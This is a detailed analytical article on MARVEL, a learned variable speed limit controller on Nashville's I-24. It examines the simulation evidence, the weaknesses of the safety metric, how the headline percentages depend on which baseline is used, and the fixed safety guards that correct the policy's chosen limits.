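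When rewards don't settle, snapshots of the network from different moments in training may behave differently, so test results apply only to the snapshot tested. Three seeds can show that training doesn't usually fail, but they are too few to show how often it produces a bad policy.

### A longer road and more obedient drivers

For the test, the team modelled the full 17 miles of westbound I-24 with all 34 gantries. Each gantry had one sensor, placed at random up to 0.2 miles away. The policy got no further training. The scenarios differed from the training run as follows:

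| | Training | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (miles) | 7 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Gantries under learned control | 8 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Bottlenecks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance rate | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Simulated time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In scenario A, the inflow from the highway and the ramps also varied over time. This scenario is the closest of the three to a normal rush hour on I-24, where several bottlenecks are common. Scenarios B and C had less traffic, so that the queue would not grow beyond the edge of the simulated road.

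These choices limit what the comparison can show about compliance. The compliance rate, the number of bottlenecks and the amount of traffic all change between A and B, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference in the results. B and C give a cleaner comparison. All three scenarios have the same kind of congestion as the training run, a queue where a ramp joins the highway. None of them includes a crash, a closed lane or ice.

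Zhang and colleagues compared MARVEL with the speed-matching algorithm and with no control, running each ten times per scenario with random differences in driver behaviour. They also tested a learned variant, MARVEL-IPPO, in the same three scenarios. In IPPO (independent PPO), the critic gets only one gantry's readings, so comparing this variant with MARVEL shows whether pooling information during training helps. The simulated drivers followed TransModeler's default car-following model in both training and testing. The next section discusses how realistic such drivers are.

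### Measuring speed variation

The team's safety measure is the coefficient of variation in speed. For each gantry and moment, it takes two speeds, one from the gantry's own sensor and one from the next sensor upstream, and divides their standard deviation by their mean. For two numbers this simplifies to

(upstream speed − local speed) / (upstream speed + local speed)

if σ is the population standard deviation. The measure counts only places where traffic slows down in the direction of travel. It then discards every value of 0.1 or less and averages the rest over all gantries and times.

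A sudden drop from 70 to 30 mph between two sensors scores 40/100 = 0.40. If traffic instead follows a perfect staircase of signs, the same drop breaks into four:

| Drop (mph) | Value | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 60 | 0.08 | No |
| 60 to 50 | 0.09 | No |
| 50 to 40 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 40 to 30 | 0.14 | Yes |

The counted values average about 0.13. Once a controller has produced a decent staircase, another cannot do much better on this measure.

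Adding mild slowdowns can also improve the score, because it averages only over slowdowns that exceed 0.1. A road with a single slowdown of 0.41 scores 0.41. If a controller leaves that slowdown unchanged and creates three more of 0.13 elsewhere, the score falls to 0.20, although no driver is better off. Lower limits upstream of a queue are meant to produce mild slowdowns, so part of any improvement over no control may come from including them in the average. The comparison between MARVEL and speed-matching is less vulnerable to this problem, since both controllers lower limits in steps upstream of a queue.

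The score also measures differences in speed, not crashes. Smaller differences should mean less hard braking, but a 60% lower score doesn't mean 60% fewer crashes.

The 2023 preprint reports mobility as average travel time and average speed, both for vehicles that finished their trip before the simulation ended. The version published in *IEEE Access* (2024) reports its main mobility result as queue length, the length of road that congested traffic occupies.

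### The results by scenario

These are the averages over ten runs in the preprint:

| Scenario | Controller | Speed variation | Travel time (minutes) | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5% compliance) | None | 0.43 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| | Speed-matching | 0.17 | 20.3 | 53.7 |
| | MARVEL | 0.18 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| B (50%) | None | 0.41 | 13.0 | 65.3 |
| | Speed-matching | 0.15 | 17.1 | 52.1 |
| | MARVEL | 0.15 | 15.7 | 57.7 |
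| C (100%) | None | 0.41 | 13.4 | 62.8 |
| | Speed-matching | 0.14 | 18.9 | 46.6 |
| | MARVEL | 0.15 | 16.7 | 53.4 |

MARVEL ties the deployed rule on speed variation in scenario B and is 0.01 worse in A and C. These gaps are too small to matter much, and both controllers are close to the 0.13 of a perfect staircase. The learned policy seems to have preserved the rule's safety benefit, as far as this measure can detect one.

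MARVEL's advantage in mobility grows with compliance. The average trip is 2.2 minutes (12%) shorter under MARVEL than under speed-matching when all drivers comply, and 1.4 minutes (8%) shorter when half do. In scenario A, the difference is six seconds on a 20-minute trip, well within the variation between runs, and the 1 mph gain in average speed is no more convincing. These results would have given an agency that expected about 5% compliance little reason to replace its rule.

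Even with only 5% of drivers obeying the signs in Scenario A, both controllers cut speed variation by about 60%, almost as much as with full compliance. This is probably because cars that obey the signs slow those behind them, and Zhang and colleagues note that the effective compliance rate could be much higher than the 5% they set.

Both controllers increase average travel time compared with no control, MARVEL by 10% to 25% and speed-matching by 11% to 41%. The team expected this because it assumed that lower limits cannot recover road capacity, which the Dutch SPECIALIST algorithm is designed to do. Under that assumption, no controller can improve mobility over an uncontrolled road, only limit the loss. The simulation also leaves out the time drivers save when a crash is avoided, which could offset some of the delay.

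MARVEL delays traffic less than the speed-matching algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the importance of mobility in its reward. They also observe that the speed-matching algorithm reacts to small fluctuations that MARVEL ignores. The form of the penalties may matter as much as the mobility term. Suppose traffic passes a gantry at 44 mph while the next gantry downstream shows 70. The speed-matching algorithm, once active, posts 40. MARVEL's reward has no penalty for posting 70 there, since traffic is faster than 35 mph, and the step-down term adds a bonus for it. This reward therefore encourages a policy to leave dense but moving traffic alone, but drivers arriving at 70 mph may get no warning of traffic at 44.

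The rule may also create a feedback loop. If many drivers obey a low limit, the sensors record slow traffic, and the rule, which matches the slowest nearby speed, keeps the limit low. This would explain why the rule's disadvantage grows with compliance. It also fits the team's observation that congestion spread downstream under speed-matching but not under MARVEL.

### Two headline numbers with different baselines

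In the abstract of the published version, Zhang and colleagues report that MARVEL improves safety by 63.4% compared with no control and mobility by 58.6% compared with the deployed rule. They also distinguish the two baselines in the summary on Vanderbilt's website, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the learned controller is 63.4% safer than the rule it replaced.

In scenario B, where MARVEL lowers speed variation from 0.41 to 0.15, the two baselines give very different pictures:

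| Measure in scenario B | MARVEL against no control | MARVEL against speed-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Speed variation | 63.4% lower | No difference |
| Average travel time | 20.8% longer | 8.2% shorter |
| Average speed | 11.6% lower | 10.7% higher |

Speed-matching earns the same 63.4% in this scenario, and in scenario C it does slightly better than MARVEL, with 65.9% against 63.4%.

The reported mobility gain over the rule rose from 14.6% in the preprint to 58.6% in the published version. The first figure matches the difference in average speed with full compliance (53.4 against 46.6 mph). The second matches the difference in queue length in scenario B, where speed-matching scored 8.7 and MARVEL 3.6. Both can be correct, since most of a 17-mile trip takes place outside the queue and a much shorter queue can go with a trip that is only 8% faster. In travel time, which is what a driver would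 notice, the 58.6% gain comes to 1.4 minutes. The 58.6% figure also assumes that half of all drivers obey the speed limits, ten times the rate the team used for training.

### Which inputs drive the network's choices?

The test scores show how the policy performed in three scenarios, but not why it chose a particular limit. For that, the team used a method called integrated gradients, which divides a change in a network's output among its inputs. It starts from a baseline, here the readings one step earlier, and moves in a straight line to the current readings. For each input,

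attribution = change in the input × average sensitivity of the output to that input along the line

The attributions add up to the change in the output. For example, if the network's score for a limit of 30 rises by 0.8 from one step to the next, the method might assign 0.5 of that to the local speed, 0.2 to the local occupancy and 0.1 to the downstream gantry's limit.

The team applied this to six changes of limit: 70 to 30, 40 to 30 and 50 to 40 for slowing traffic, and 30 to 70, 30 to 40 and 40 to 50 for recovering traffic. As described earlier, local readings mattered most at the edges of congestion, and the neighbour's limit mattered most in between. The upstream readings also mattered when the policy raised a limit straight from 30 to 70, which suggests that the upstream sensor is useful mainly for deciding when a jam is over.

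The formula also gives an attribution of zero to any input that hasn't changed since the previous step, however strongly the network depends on it. If the next gantry has been showing 30 for ten minutes, that limit may be the main reason why this gantry shows 40, but its attribution will still be zero. All six cases are also changes that the policy made, so the analysis can't explain why a limit stayed the same. This matters because the most dangerous error for a speed limit controller is to leave a sign at 70 when a queue is approaching.

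## How much does a win in simulation prove?

A win in simulation is a good reason to test a controller further, but it is weak evidence of how the controller will perform on a road. In TransModeler, MARVEL evened out speeds about as well as the deployed rule and delayed traffic less. Concluding from this that MARVEL was ready for a field trial requires assuming that the simulated traffic resembled I-24, that the comparison was fair to the deployed rule, that smaller speed differences mean fewer crashes, and that real drivers respond to the signs as simulated drivers do.

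### What counts as a calibrated model

Every microsimulation program comes with default settings for how closely drivers follow each other, how fast they react and how small a gap they accept when changing lanes. Calibration means adjusting these settings until the model reproduces traffic that sensors recorded on a particular road. Validation means checking the adjusted model against data that were not used to adjust it.

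Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, the federal guidance on microsimulation, set out a procedure:

1. Sort recorded days into groups with similar demand, weather and incidents.
2. In each group, pick the real day that comes closest to the average. Averaging the days themselves would blend a day with a crash and a day without one into traffic that never existed.
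3. Simulate that day and compare it with the recorded data every 15 minutes. The comparison needs at least one measure of travel time or speed and one of the bottleneck, such as how long the queue lasts.
4. Adjust the settings until a single run meets four criteria for every measure.

The criteria are based on the natural variation between days. In the table, σ is the standard deviation between days at a given time of day, and D is the average difference between the chosen day and the other days in its group. The last column gives the guidance's example, a morning commute of about 25 minutes in an invented city.

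| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few outliers | 95% of simulated values within 1.96σ of the chosen day (with fewer than 20 values, one may miss) | 16 of 17: pass |
| Mostly close | Two thirds within 1σ, including two critical moments of the rush hour | 14 of 17, including both moments: pass |
| Small average error | At most D | 1.1 minutes, limit 1.84: pass |
| Little bias | Average over- or underestimate of at most D/3 | 1.0 minute, limit 0.61: fail |

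A model that makes a 25-minute trip one minute too long on average therefore needs more work.

For I-24, Zhang and colleagues kept TransModeler's default car-following model and settings in both training and testing because they wanted to evaluate every controller on an established commercial simulator. But default settings "do not represent a calibrated model", according to federal guidance by Wunderlich and colleagues, and *13.5 Calibration*, a chapter of the Texas transportation department's manual, repeats the point. Although the federal guidance isn't binding and is mainly meant to help agencies choose between road projects, the simulated drivers on I-24 were uncalibrated by its standard.

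Small errors in these settings can matter a lot, because following distance and reaction time help determine how many vehicles get through a merge. In MARVEL's training run, about 9,400 vehicles per hour head for the merge. Suppose the real road can pass 8,000 of them (an invented figure). The queue then grows by 1,400 vehicles per hour. If simulated drivers follow a little too closely and 8,400 get through, the simulated queue grows by only 1,000. A 5% error in capacity thus causes an error of nearly 30% in the growth of the queue.

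Some of this error cancels out, since MARVEL and the rule faced the same simulated drivers. But MARVEL learned from those drivers for 12.5 hours, and it may rely on habits that real drivers don't have. Engineers designed the rule's logic without the simulator, so the rule is less exposed to this problem.

Calibration wouldn't have removed the doubt entirely. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) warns that a model calibrated to existing conditions can be inaccurate for improvements that change those conditions. Data from before the signs went up can't show how drivers react to them. However, the speed-matching rule began running on I-24 in 2023, so recordings of traffic under changing limits existed before MARVEL took over. The team could have replayed the rule's limits in the simulator and checked whether simulated traffic slowed as real traffic had.

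### Ten runs of the same rush hour

Two runs of a simulation differ because the program draws drivers' habits and arrival times at random. An analyst can estimate how many runs an average needs with this formula:

N = (t × s / (e × m))²

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation from a few initial runs, and e is the error the analyst will accept, as a share of the mean. The factor t comes from a statistical table. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend four initial runs, for which t is 3.182 at 95% confidence. With ten initial runs, it falls to 2.262.

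Take the rule's longest queue in scenario B, the one in which half of all drivers obey the signs. Over ten runs it averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 1.8. To know this average to within 5%, the team would have needed

(2.262 × 1.8 / (0.05 × 8.7))² = 87.6, or 88 runs.

For a tolerance of 15%, the same calculation gives ten runs, the number the team did. Utah's modelling guidelines, *Calibration & Validation*, also recommend at least ten. A tolerance of 15% is precise enough here because MARVEL's longest queue averaged 3.6.

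Even in scenario A, where the averages were 7.2 and 6.2, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. With standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is about 3.2, well above the 1.73 needed for significance at the 95% level.

Running each scenario ten times only rules out luck from random variation between runs. Wunderlich and colleagues describe that variation as "markedly low" compared with the variation caused by changes in demand, incidents and weather, so the ten runs are close to ten repeats of one rush hour. They show that MARVEL reliably has shorter queues than the rule in that rush hour, but even more runs of the same scenario wouldn't show how it would do on a wet Friday or after a crash.

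### Was the rule tuned as hard as the policy?

A learned controller can easily beat an untuned rule. Zhang and colleagues report that they "carefully searched" the rule's thresholds for the best performance, but they don't say which score they optimized or in which traffic conditions. Thresholds that work well when 5% of drivers obey may work poorly when half do, and the rule's largest losses came in the scenarios with high compliance.

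The team also had more freedom to improve the policy than the rule. It chose the policy's inputs, reward weights and the number of gantries used in training by experiment, and had already replaced an earlier design, while the rule kept its basic structure throughout. The comparison is reasonable for an agency deciding whether to replace this particular rule. It doesn't show that learned controllers beat rules in general, because an engineer with the same amount of time might have modified the rule to ignore brief fluctuations.

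A bigger problem is how the team measured queues. They counted every stretch where traffic averaged less than 35 mph as queue. The rule posts 30 mph near slow traffic, so drivers who obey the sign lengthen the "queue" even if the jam has not grown. In scenario B, the longest queue was 1.5 with no control, 3.6 under MARVEL and 8.7 under the rule. Some of the rule's disadvantage is real, since the average trip was also 8% shorter under MARVEL. But the longest queue was 59% shorter, and part of the gap between those two figures probably comes from counting drivers who obeyed the sign as congestion.

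### Speed differences instead of crashes

A traffic simulator can't normally count crashes, because its vehicles follow rules that keep them from hitting each other. Researchers instead use a surrogate safety measure, something they expect to rise and fall with crashes. A common one is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car at 70 mph is 300 feet behind one at 30 mph, the gap closes at about 59 feet per second and the time-to-collision is about five seconds.

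In *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why controllers rarely use such measures. The measures capture risk well, but no agency can collect them across a whole network in real time, and a speed limit doesn't directly control the gap between two cars. Averages from roadside sensors are available everywhere and respond to speed limits, but they indicate collision risk less precisely.

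The I-24 team's measure compares the average speed at one sensor with the average at the next, so it doesn't capture speed differences between vehicles at the same place. This is a particular concern when few drivers obey the signs. If 5 cars in 100 slow to 40 mph for a sign and the other 95 pass them at 70, the average is still 68.5 mph and the measure hardly changes, even though drivers are now braking behind the slow cars and swerving around them.

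Ma and colleagues fitted equations that predict the risk of collisions where vehicles join and leave an expressway. For most tasks, their model scored above 0.80 on a measure called AUC. Given one dangerous and one safe situation chosen at random, it has a more than 80% chance of ranking the dangerous one as riskier. They also had to fit separate models for different sections of road, because the causes of collisions differ between them.

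No such equation links speed variation to crashes on I-24, so the simulation can't predict how many crashes a given drop in variation would prevent. There is still good reason to think that less variation would mean fewer crashes. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Belgian study by De Pauw and colleagues, which found 18% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer rear-end collisions after variable limits were introduced.

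### How many drivers obey?

MARVEL's advantage depends heavily on how many drivers are assumed to obey the speed limits. Its longest queue was 14% shorter than the rule's when 5% of drivers obeyed, 59% shorter when half did, and 45% shorter when all did. Compliance may not explain all of the difference between 14% and 59%, since the first scenario differs in other ways too. But a reader who sees only the 59% could expect about four times the benefit that the simulation predicts at 5%, the compliance rate the team thought realistic.

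At 5% compliance and a flow of 1,850 vehicles per hour in each lane, a compliant car passes in each lane about every 39 seconds. Whether it slows the drivers behind it depends on how readily they change lanes to overtake, so the simulated effect of compliance depends on how well the simulator models overtaking.

The team also set a fixed compliance rate for each scenario, although on the real I-24 it varies by lane and time of day. Simulated drivers can't lose trust in the signs, so the same share of them keeps obeying even when the limits are absurd.

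### Measuring the gap between simulation and road

Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how much the simulator's data differed from the road's. This is the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must change to match those in the other. For example, turning speeds of 60, 65 and 70 mph into 50, 60 and 70 mph takes changes of 10, 5 and 0 mph, so the distance is their average, 5 mph.

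The team drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the westbound rush hour on each of ten real days, then compared all 20 sets with each other. The simulated runs were very similar, while the real days differed noticeably. The distance between simulated and real sets was larger than the distances within either group. This fits the federal guidance, since random seeds produced much less variety than ordinary day-to-day changes.

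The results appear as a heat map without numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the gap is or which readings cause it. The paper also came out after the launch, and it doesn't describe a maximum gap that would have stopped the deployment. Zhang and colleagues call the policy robust to the mismatch because the fixed rules that check its output rarely changed it. That is encouraging, but a speed limit can satisfy every fixed rule and still be posted too late to warn drivers.

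One source of mismatch is easy to identify: the policy trained on 60-second readings that arrived once a minute, but on the road it gets 90-second averages every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that the data rate changed as the system evolved. Here is what the policy would read if traffic suddenly slowed from 70 to 20 mph at the start of a minute, assuming a simple average:

| Seconds after the drop | Reading in training (mph) | Reading on the road (mph) |
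|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 (old reading) | 53 |
| 60 | 20 | 37 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 |

On the road, the policy's speed readings show the first sign of a slowdown earlier than in simulation but take longer to show it clearly. After a minute, the reading is still above 35 mph. At or below that speed, the reward penalized every limit except 30 mph. The policy may still work well, since its training also included intermediate speeds. Repeating the simulated comparison with the new timing would have been an easy way to find out, but the deployment paper reports no such test.

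The sensors differ in other ways too. The simulator had one sensor per gantry, and it never failed. On the road, the software fills in missing values and, where several sensors lie between two gantries, uses the one with the most critical reading. In their later assessment, Zhang and colleagues list delayed and inaccurate data among the reasons field tests are necessary.

### What other recent studies compare against

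The I-24 study looks better next to more recent work. Of four studies from 2025 and 2026, three cover setting speed limits, and none of those three bases its main result on a comparison with a deployed speed limit rule, though four studies are too few to represent the field.

In *Self-Regulating Cars*, Bhardwaj, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) simulated a road network in Mainz, Germany, and reported 5% more throughput and 13% less delay than with no control. They had planned to compare their controller with SCATS and SCOOT, two widely known traffic signal systems, but couldn't get licences, so they wrote simplified versions. They compared these with a hand-designed forerunner of the learned controller on a single merge. They did, however, tune their simulated drivers to produce realistic relationships between speed, density and flow. Ma and colleagues compared their controller, which combines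 learning with model predictive control, only with other controllers of those two types.

Araab, Ahmadi and Basiri (2026), in *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control*, trained a policy to set speed limits and reverse lanes on an artificial grid of streets. The policy cut daily delay by 90% compared with leaving the streets as they were, and by 85% compared with a tuned program for balancing lanes. But when the researchers examined its parts, they found that the learned speed limits added delay. When they restricted the policy to two-way streets, it reduced delay only about as much as the balancing program, which by these figures removes about a third of the delay. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on making two-way streets one-way. If the researchers had reported only the total, the speed limits would have looked successful.

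Only one of the four used an algorithm with a record on real roads for comparison. In *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali (2026) trained a controller for ramp metering, which uses traffic signals to limit how many cars join a highway. They compared it with ALINEA, an established rule that adjusts the signals to keep occupancy on the highway near a target. Over 50 simulated hours, the learned controller reduced total travel time by 11.4% and ramp queue spillback from 456 seconds to 69. The learned controller's reward heavily penalizes long ramp queues, while ALINEA's target concerns only the highway, which makes the reduction in spillback less surprising.

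The study's new idea was to add data from individual connected cars, but those data account for very little of the gain. A simpler learned controller without them came within 0.85% on travel time. Mehamlia and colleagues trained each design only once, so a difference that small could be due to luck in training. They acknowledge that their standard deviations describe differences between traffic scenarios, not training runs.

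These studies mostly vary the amount or pattern of traffic. Mehamlia and colleagues tested their controller on the same 1.2 km of road they used to train it. Ma and colleagues went further and tested under randomly fluctuating demand, where their hybrid did much better than controllers that relied on learning alone. They warn that learned policies easily overfit the environment they are trained in. Vanderbilt's tests were more demanding in some respects, because they also changed the road, the number of gantries and the compliance rate.

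### What simulation is good for

Simulation is much better at showing that a controller is bad than at showing that it is good. MARVEL-IPPO, the variant trained without pooled information, failed to show 30 mph in congested traffic about 55 times per run in scenario A, compared with about 19 times for MARVEL. It would have passed on queue length alone, since its longest queue was 5.8, compared with 6.0 for MARVEL. The team could reject it without knowing much about real drivers, because a sign that shows 70 mph over a standing queue is wrong however drivers respond.

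Rejecting it through a road trial would have taken weeks and put drivers at risk. In the simulator, the team compared five options in three scenarios with ten runs each, covering 450 hours of traffic. The team could also test every controller on nearly the same traffic, which no road trial can do. Edmonton had to compare August days with May days, and the Dutch had no control group.

An agency can also simulate events that it would never create on purpose. Some programs let an analyst choose where a crash happens, how long it blocks the road and how much passing drivers slow down to look. Analysts can simulate wet roads and poor visibility too, although data for calibrating them are harder to find. The three I-24 scenarios contain no such events, so they don't use one of the simulator's main advantages.

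Wunderlich and colleagues also recommend sensitivity tests, in which analysts change uncertain assumptions and check whether the conclusion holds. For I-24, such tests could have varied compliance while keeping traffic the same, or made simulated drivers follow more closely or react more slowly. If MARVEL had lost its advantage when drivers followed 10% more closely, the team would have known to measure following distances on I-24 before going further.

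## Which fixed rules stand between the learned policy and the road signs?

On I-24, four fixed rules limit what the learned policy can post on the signs. The first acts before the policy chooses, removing every option that would break the step-down rule. The other three are safety guards that correct a limit after the policy has chosen it. They keep limits close to actual traffic speeds, keep them at or below each segment's maximum, and remove a high limit between two lower ones.

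Training couldn't guarantee any of this. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues counted how often MARVEL broke the step-down rule despite the penalty in its reward. It averaged 0.9 violations per run in scenario A, none in B and 2.0 in C. If each of the 34 gantries chose a limit once a minute for three hours, a run had about 6,100 decisions. Violations were therefore rare, but the real system made 34 million decisions in its first six months. At scenario A's rate, about 5,000 of them would have broken the rule.

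### Deleting illegal choices

The rule that prevents this is called invalid action masking. The network scores all five limits, and the mask then deletes every limit for which

limit > limit at the next gantry downstream + 10

If the next gantry shows 30, the policy can choose only 30 or 40. If it shows 50, the policy can choose anything up to 60, and if it shows 60 or 70, the mask removes no options. The policy always has at least one choice because 30 is always allowed. The software starts at the downstream end, so it knows what the next gantry will show before it sets each limit.

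With the mask, violations fell to zero in all three scenarios, and performance hardly changed. The longest queue went from 6.0 to 6.2 in scenario A, from 3.7 to 3.6 in B and from 6.4 to 6.5 in C. The mask could have hurt performance more, because the team applied it only after training the network.

### Matching the speed of traffic

The traffic management center wants posted limits close to actual speeds. A guard called speed matching enforces this. It has the same name as the old algorithm, but it changes only the policy's most extreme choices. In the table, v is the measured speed and f(v) is the next multiple of 10 above it, so f(18) = 20 and f(33) = 40.

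| Policy's choice (mph) | Limit after speed matching |
|---|---|
| 30 | The lower of f(v) and the next gantry's limit + 10, but at least 30 |
| 40, 50 or 60 | Unchanged |
| 70, with occupancy at or above a threshold | f(v), but at least 30 and at most 70 |
| 70, with occupancy below the threshold | Unchanged |

The rules therefore allow a 30 mph limit only where traffic is moving at less than 30 mph, and a 70 mph limit in dense traffic only where traffic is moving at 60 mph or more.

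The guard also raises the policy's choice from 30 to 40 where traffic flows freely and the next gantry shows 30. The reward scores the two limits equally there.

At speeds from 30 to 35 mph, the guard conflicts with the training reward. The reward penalized every limit except 30, but f(v) is 40, so the guard overrides the policy when it chooses 30 as trained.

The formula also has an odd jump. Suppose traffic averages 53 mph and the next gantry shows 70. If the policy chooses 40, the sign shows 40, but if it chooses a more cautious 30, the guard raises the limit to 60.

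### Local maximums and lone high limits

Most segments have a maximum of 70 mph, but some have 65 or 55, and operators can set their own maximums, for example during roadworks. The policy has no input for the local maximum, because all gantries share one network, so it can choose 70 where the legal limit is 55. The guard for this is simple:

new limit = min(limit, segment's maximum)

The last guard is called "debounce". A bounce is a run of limits that are all higher than the limits on either side of it. Local design rules forbid a bounce of a single gantry, such as 30, 60, 50 in the direction of travel, which would invite drivers to speed up for half a mile and then slow down again. The guard replaces the lone high limit:

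new limit = max(limit before it, limit after it)

The sequence becomes 30, 50, 50. Longer bounces are legal.

The team's first deployment paper, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), has min in this formula where the 2025 paper has max. For example, max changes the sequence 30, 60, 50, 40 to 30, 50, 50, 40, which is legal, but min changes it to 30, 30, 50, 40, where the 50 stands alone between lower limits. The software works upstream and has already passed that gantry, so a single pass would leave the forbidden pattern in place.

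After debounce, the limits go to SmartWay CS, the traffic management center's own software, for the final constraint check. SmartWay CS is separate from the program that runs the policy and the guards, so this second check could catch a bug in them. Zhang and colleagues don't describe what SmartWay CS does with a limit that fails.

### One row of gantries, step by step

In the following example, drivers pass six gantries from A to F. The speeds and maximums are invented. The slow patches are at A and C. F, the last gantry on the road, has a maximum of 55 mph, and the others have 70 mph. Occupancy at D, E and F is below the threshold.

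| Gantry | Traffic speed | Network's top choice | After the mask | After speed matching | After the maximum | After debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 62 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 33 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 64 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 66 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| F | 67 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |

The software masks and speed-matches one gantry at a time, starting at F. Nothing changes at F, E or D. At C, traffic is moving at 33 mph, so speed matching raises the policy's choice from 30 to 40 mph. That 40 becomes an input for B, where the mask removes 60 and 70 and the policy picks 50 from the remaining limits. At A, traffic is slower than 30 mph, so the policy's choice of 30 stays.

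Next, the software applies the maximums, which lowers F from 70 to 55. Finally, debounce lowers B from 50 to 40 because it is a single 50 between a 30 and a 40.

Drivers now see 70 mph at E and 55 mph at F, a drop of 15 mph, even though the mask had ruled out drops of more than 10 mph.

### Can a later correction undo an earlier one?

Of the three corrections, only the one for local maximums can undo the mask's guarantee.

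**Speed matching** is safe. When it changes a 30 mph limit, its formula keeps the result within 10 mph of the next gantry's limit. It can only lower a 70, and the mask allows a 70 only if the next gantry shows at least 60. The software then passes the corrected limit upstream for the next mask to use.

**Debounce** is safe too. It lowers a limit that was at most 10 mph above the one after it, so that drop can't grow. With max, the new limit is at least as high as the one before it, so no new drop appears between the two.

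**The maximums** are the problem because the software applies them after choosing every limit and doesn't reapply the mask. If F's maximum is 55, the policy still treats F as showing 70 (or 60) when it chooses for E. Debounce usually doesn't change a drop from 70 to 55 because it doesn't count as a bounce. If the slow patch had been at D instead of C, debounce would have lowered E's 70 to 55, but only because the 70 would then have stood alone.

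A segment with a maximum of 65 causes no trouble next to one with 70, since the drop is then at most 10 mph. The same is true of a 55 after a 65. In general, the guarantee survives if the maximums themselves never fall by more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next. To see why, call the limits at two neighbouring gantries u (upstream) and d (downstream), and their maximums U and D. If u ≤ d + 10 and U ≤ D + 10, then

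min(u, U) ≤ min(d + 10, D + 10) = min(d, D) + 10

An agency can therefore check a short list of maximums once instead of millions of decisions. But it has to repeat the check whenever an operator sets a temporary maximum. If roadworks need a maximum of 45 mph on a 70 mph stretch, the two gantries before them need maximums of 65 and 55 mph.

On the westbound side, the six gantries with lower maximums are closest to downtown Nashville, so drivers reach them after the 70 mph segments. Zhang and colleagues report maximums of 65 and 55 mph but don't give their order. If a 65 mph segment comes between the 70 and 55 mph segments, the permanent signs pose no problem. Otherwise, a 15 mph drop would appear whenever the road is clear, and SmartWay CS would have to reject it or allow it as an exception.

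Such a drop may not be illegal. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 10 mph rule to the federal manual on traffic signs and say it applies to groups of signs that indicate slowing traffic. The section on speed limit signs in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) allows variable limits and requires multiples of 5 mph, but sets no maximum drop. Delaware's version of the manual, in the Delaware Administrative Code's *Reduced Speed Limit Ahead Sign (W3-5, W3-5-DE)*, recommends an advance sign for reductions of more than 10 mph. So a permanent drop from 70 to 55 mph may need only an extra sign. A temporary drop in dense traffic is more worrying, because drivers may not expect it.

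### Who was in control for six months?

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each guard changed the policy's output between March 8 and September 8, 2024. These are average daily shares of all decisions:

| Gantries and period | Policy | Speed matching | Maximum | Debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, westbound | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All, westbound peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
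| All, eastbound | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| All, eastbound peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph maximum, westbound | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 70 mph maximum, westbound peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 70 mph maximum, eastbound | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 70 mph maximum, eastbound peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |

The well-known figure of 98% covers only the gantries with a maximum of 70 mph. Over all gantries, the policy's output reached the signs unchanged 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. Leaving out the other gantries is reasonable if the question is how well the policy reads traffic, since turning 70 into 55 on an open road corrects a design choice and not a misjudgement. (The 2025 paper counts six such gantries in each direction, while the 2024 paper counts six westbound and four eastbound.)

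The peak hours are more informative because for most of the day traffic flows freely, the policy posts 70 and the guards have nothing to correct. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even on the 70 mph gantries, compared with 2.4% over the whole day. If the peak lasts four hours, it accounts for nearly all of the day's interventions (13.5% × 4/24 = 2.25%), so the guards override the policy mostly when the signs matter.

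Some of these disagreements may not be errors in the policy, because peak traffic often moves at 30 to 35 mph, where the guard overrides the limit that training rewarded. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the interventions fall in that range. A reader could count them for one westbound morning using the dataset from Lab-Work, which records the traffic speed, the policy's output and the limit after each guard.

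The Policy column also includes limits that the policy chose after the mask had removed others. If the next gantry shows 30 and the mask removes three of the five options, the policy's choice between the remaining two is still counted in that column. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often the network's top choice was illegal.

### Agreement is not correctness

CPS-VO's one-year announcement, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, lists "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention". The figure measures how often the policy's output already satisfied the guards, not how effective the system was.

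By the published formulas, a controller that showed 60 mph at every gantry, day and night, would score 100% without intervention, even while showing 60 over standing traffic. On the 70 mph gantries, the mask would delete nothing, because every neighbour would also show 60. Speed matching never changes a 60, the limit is below the maximum, and identical limits can't form a bounce.

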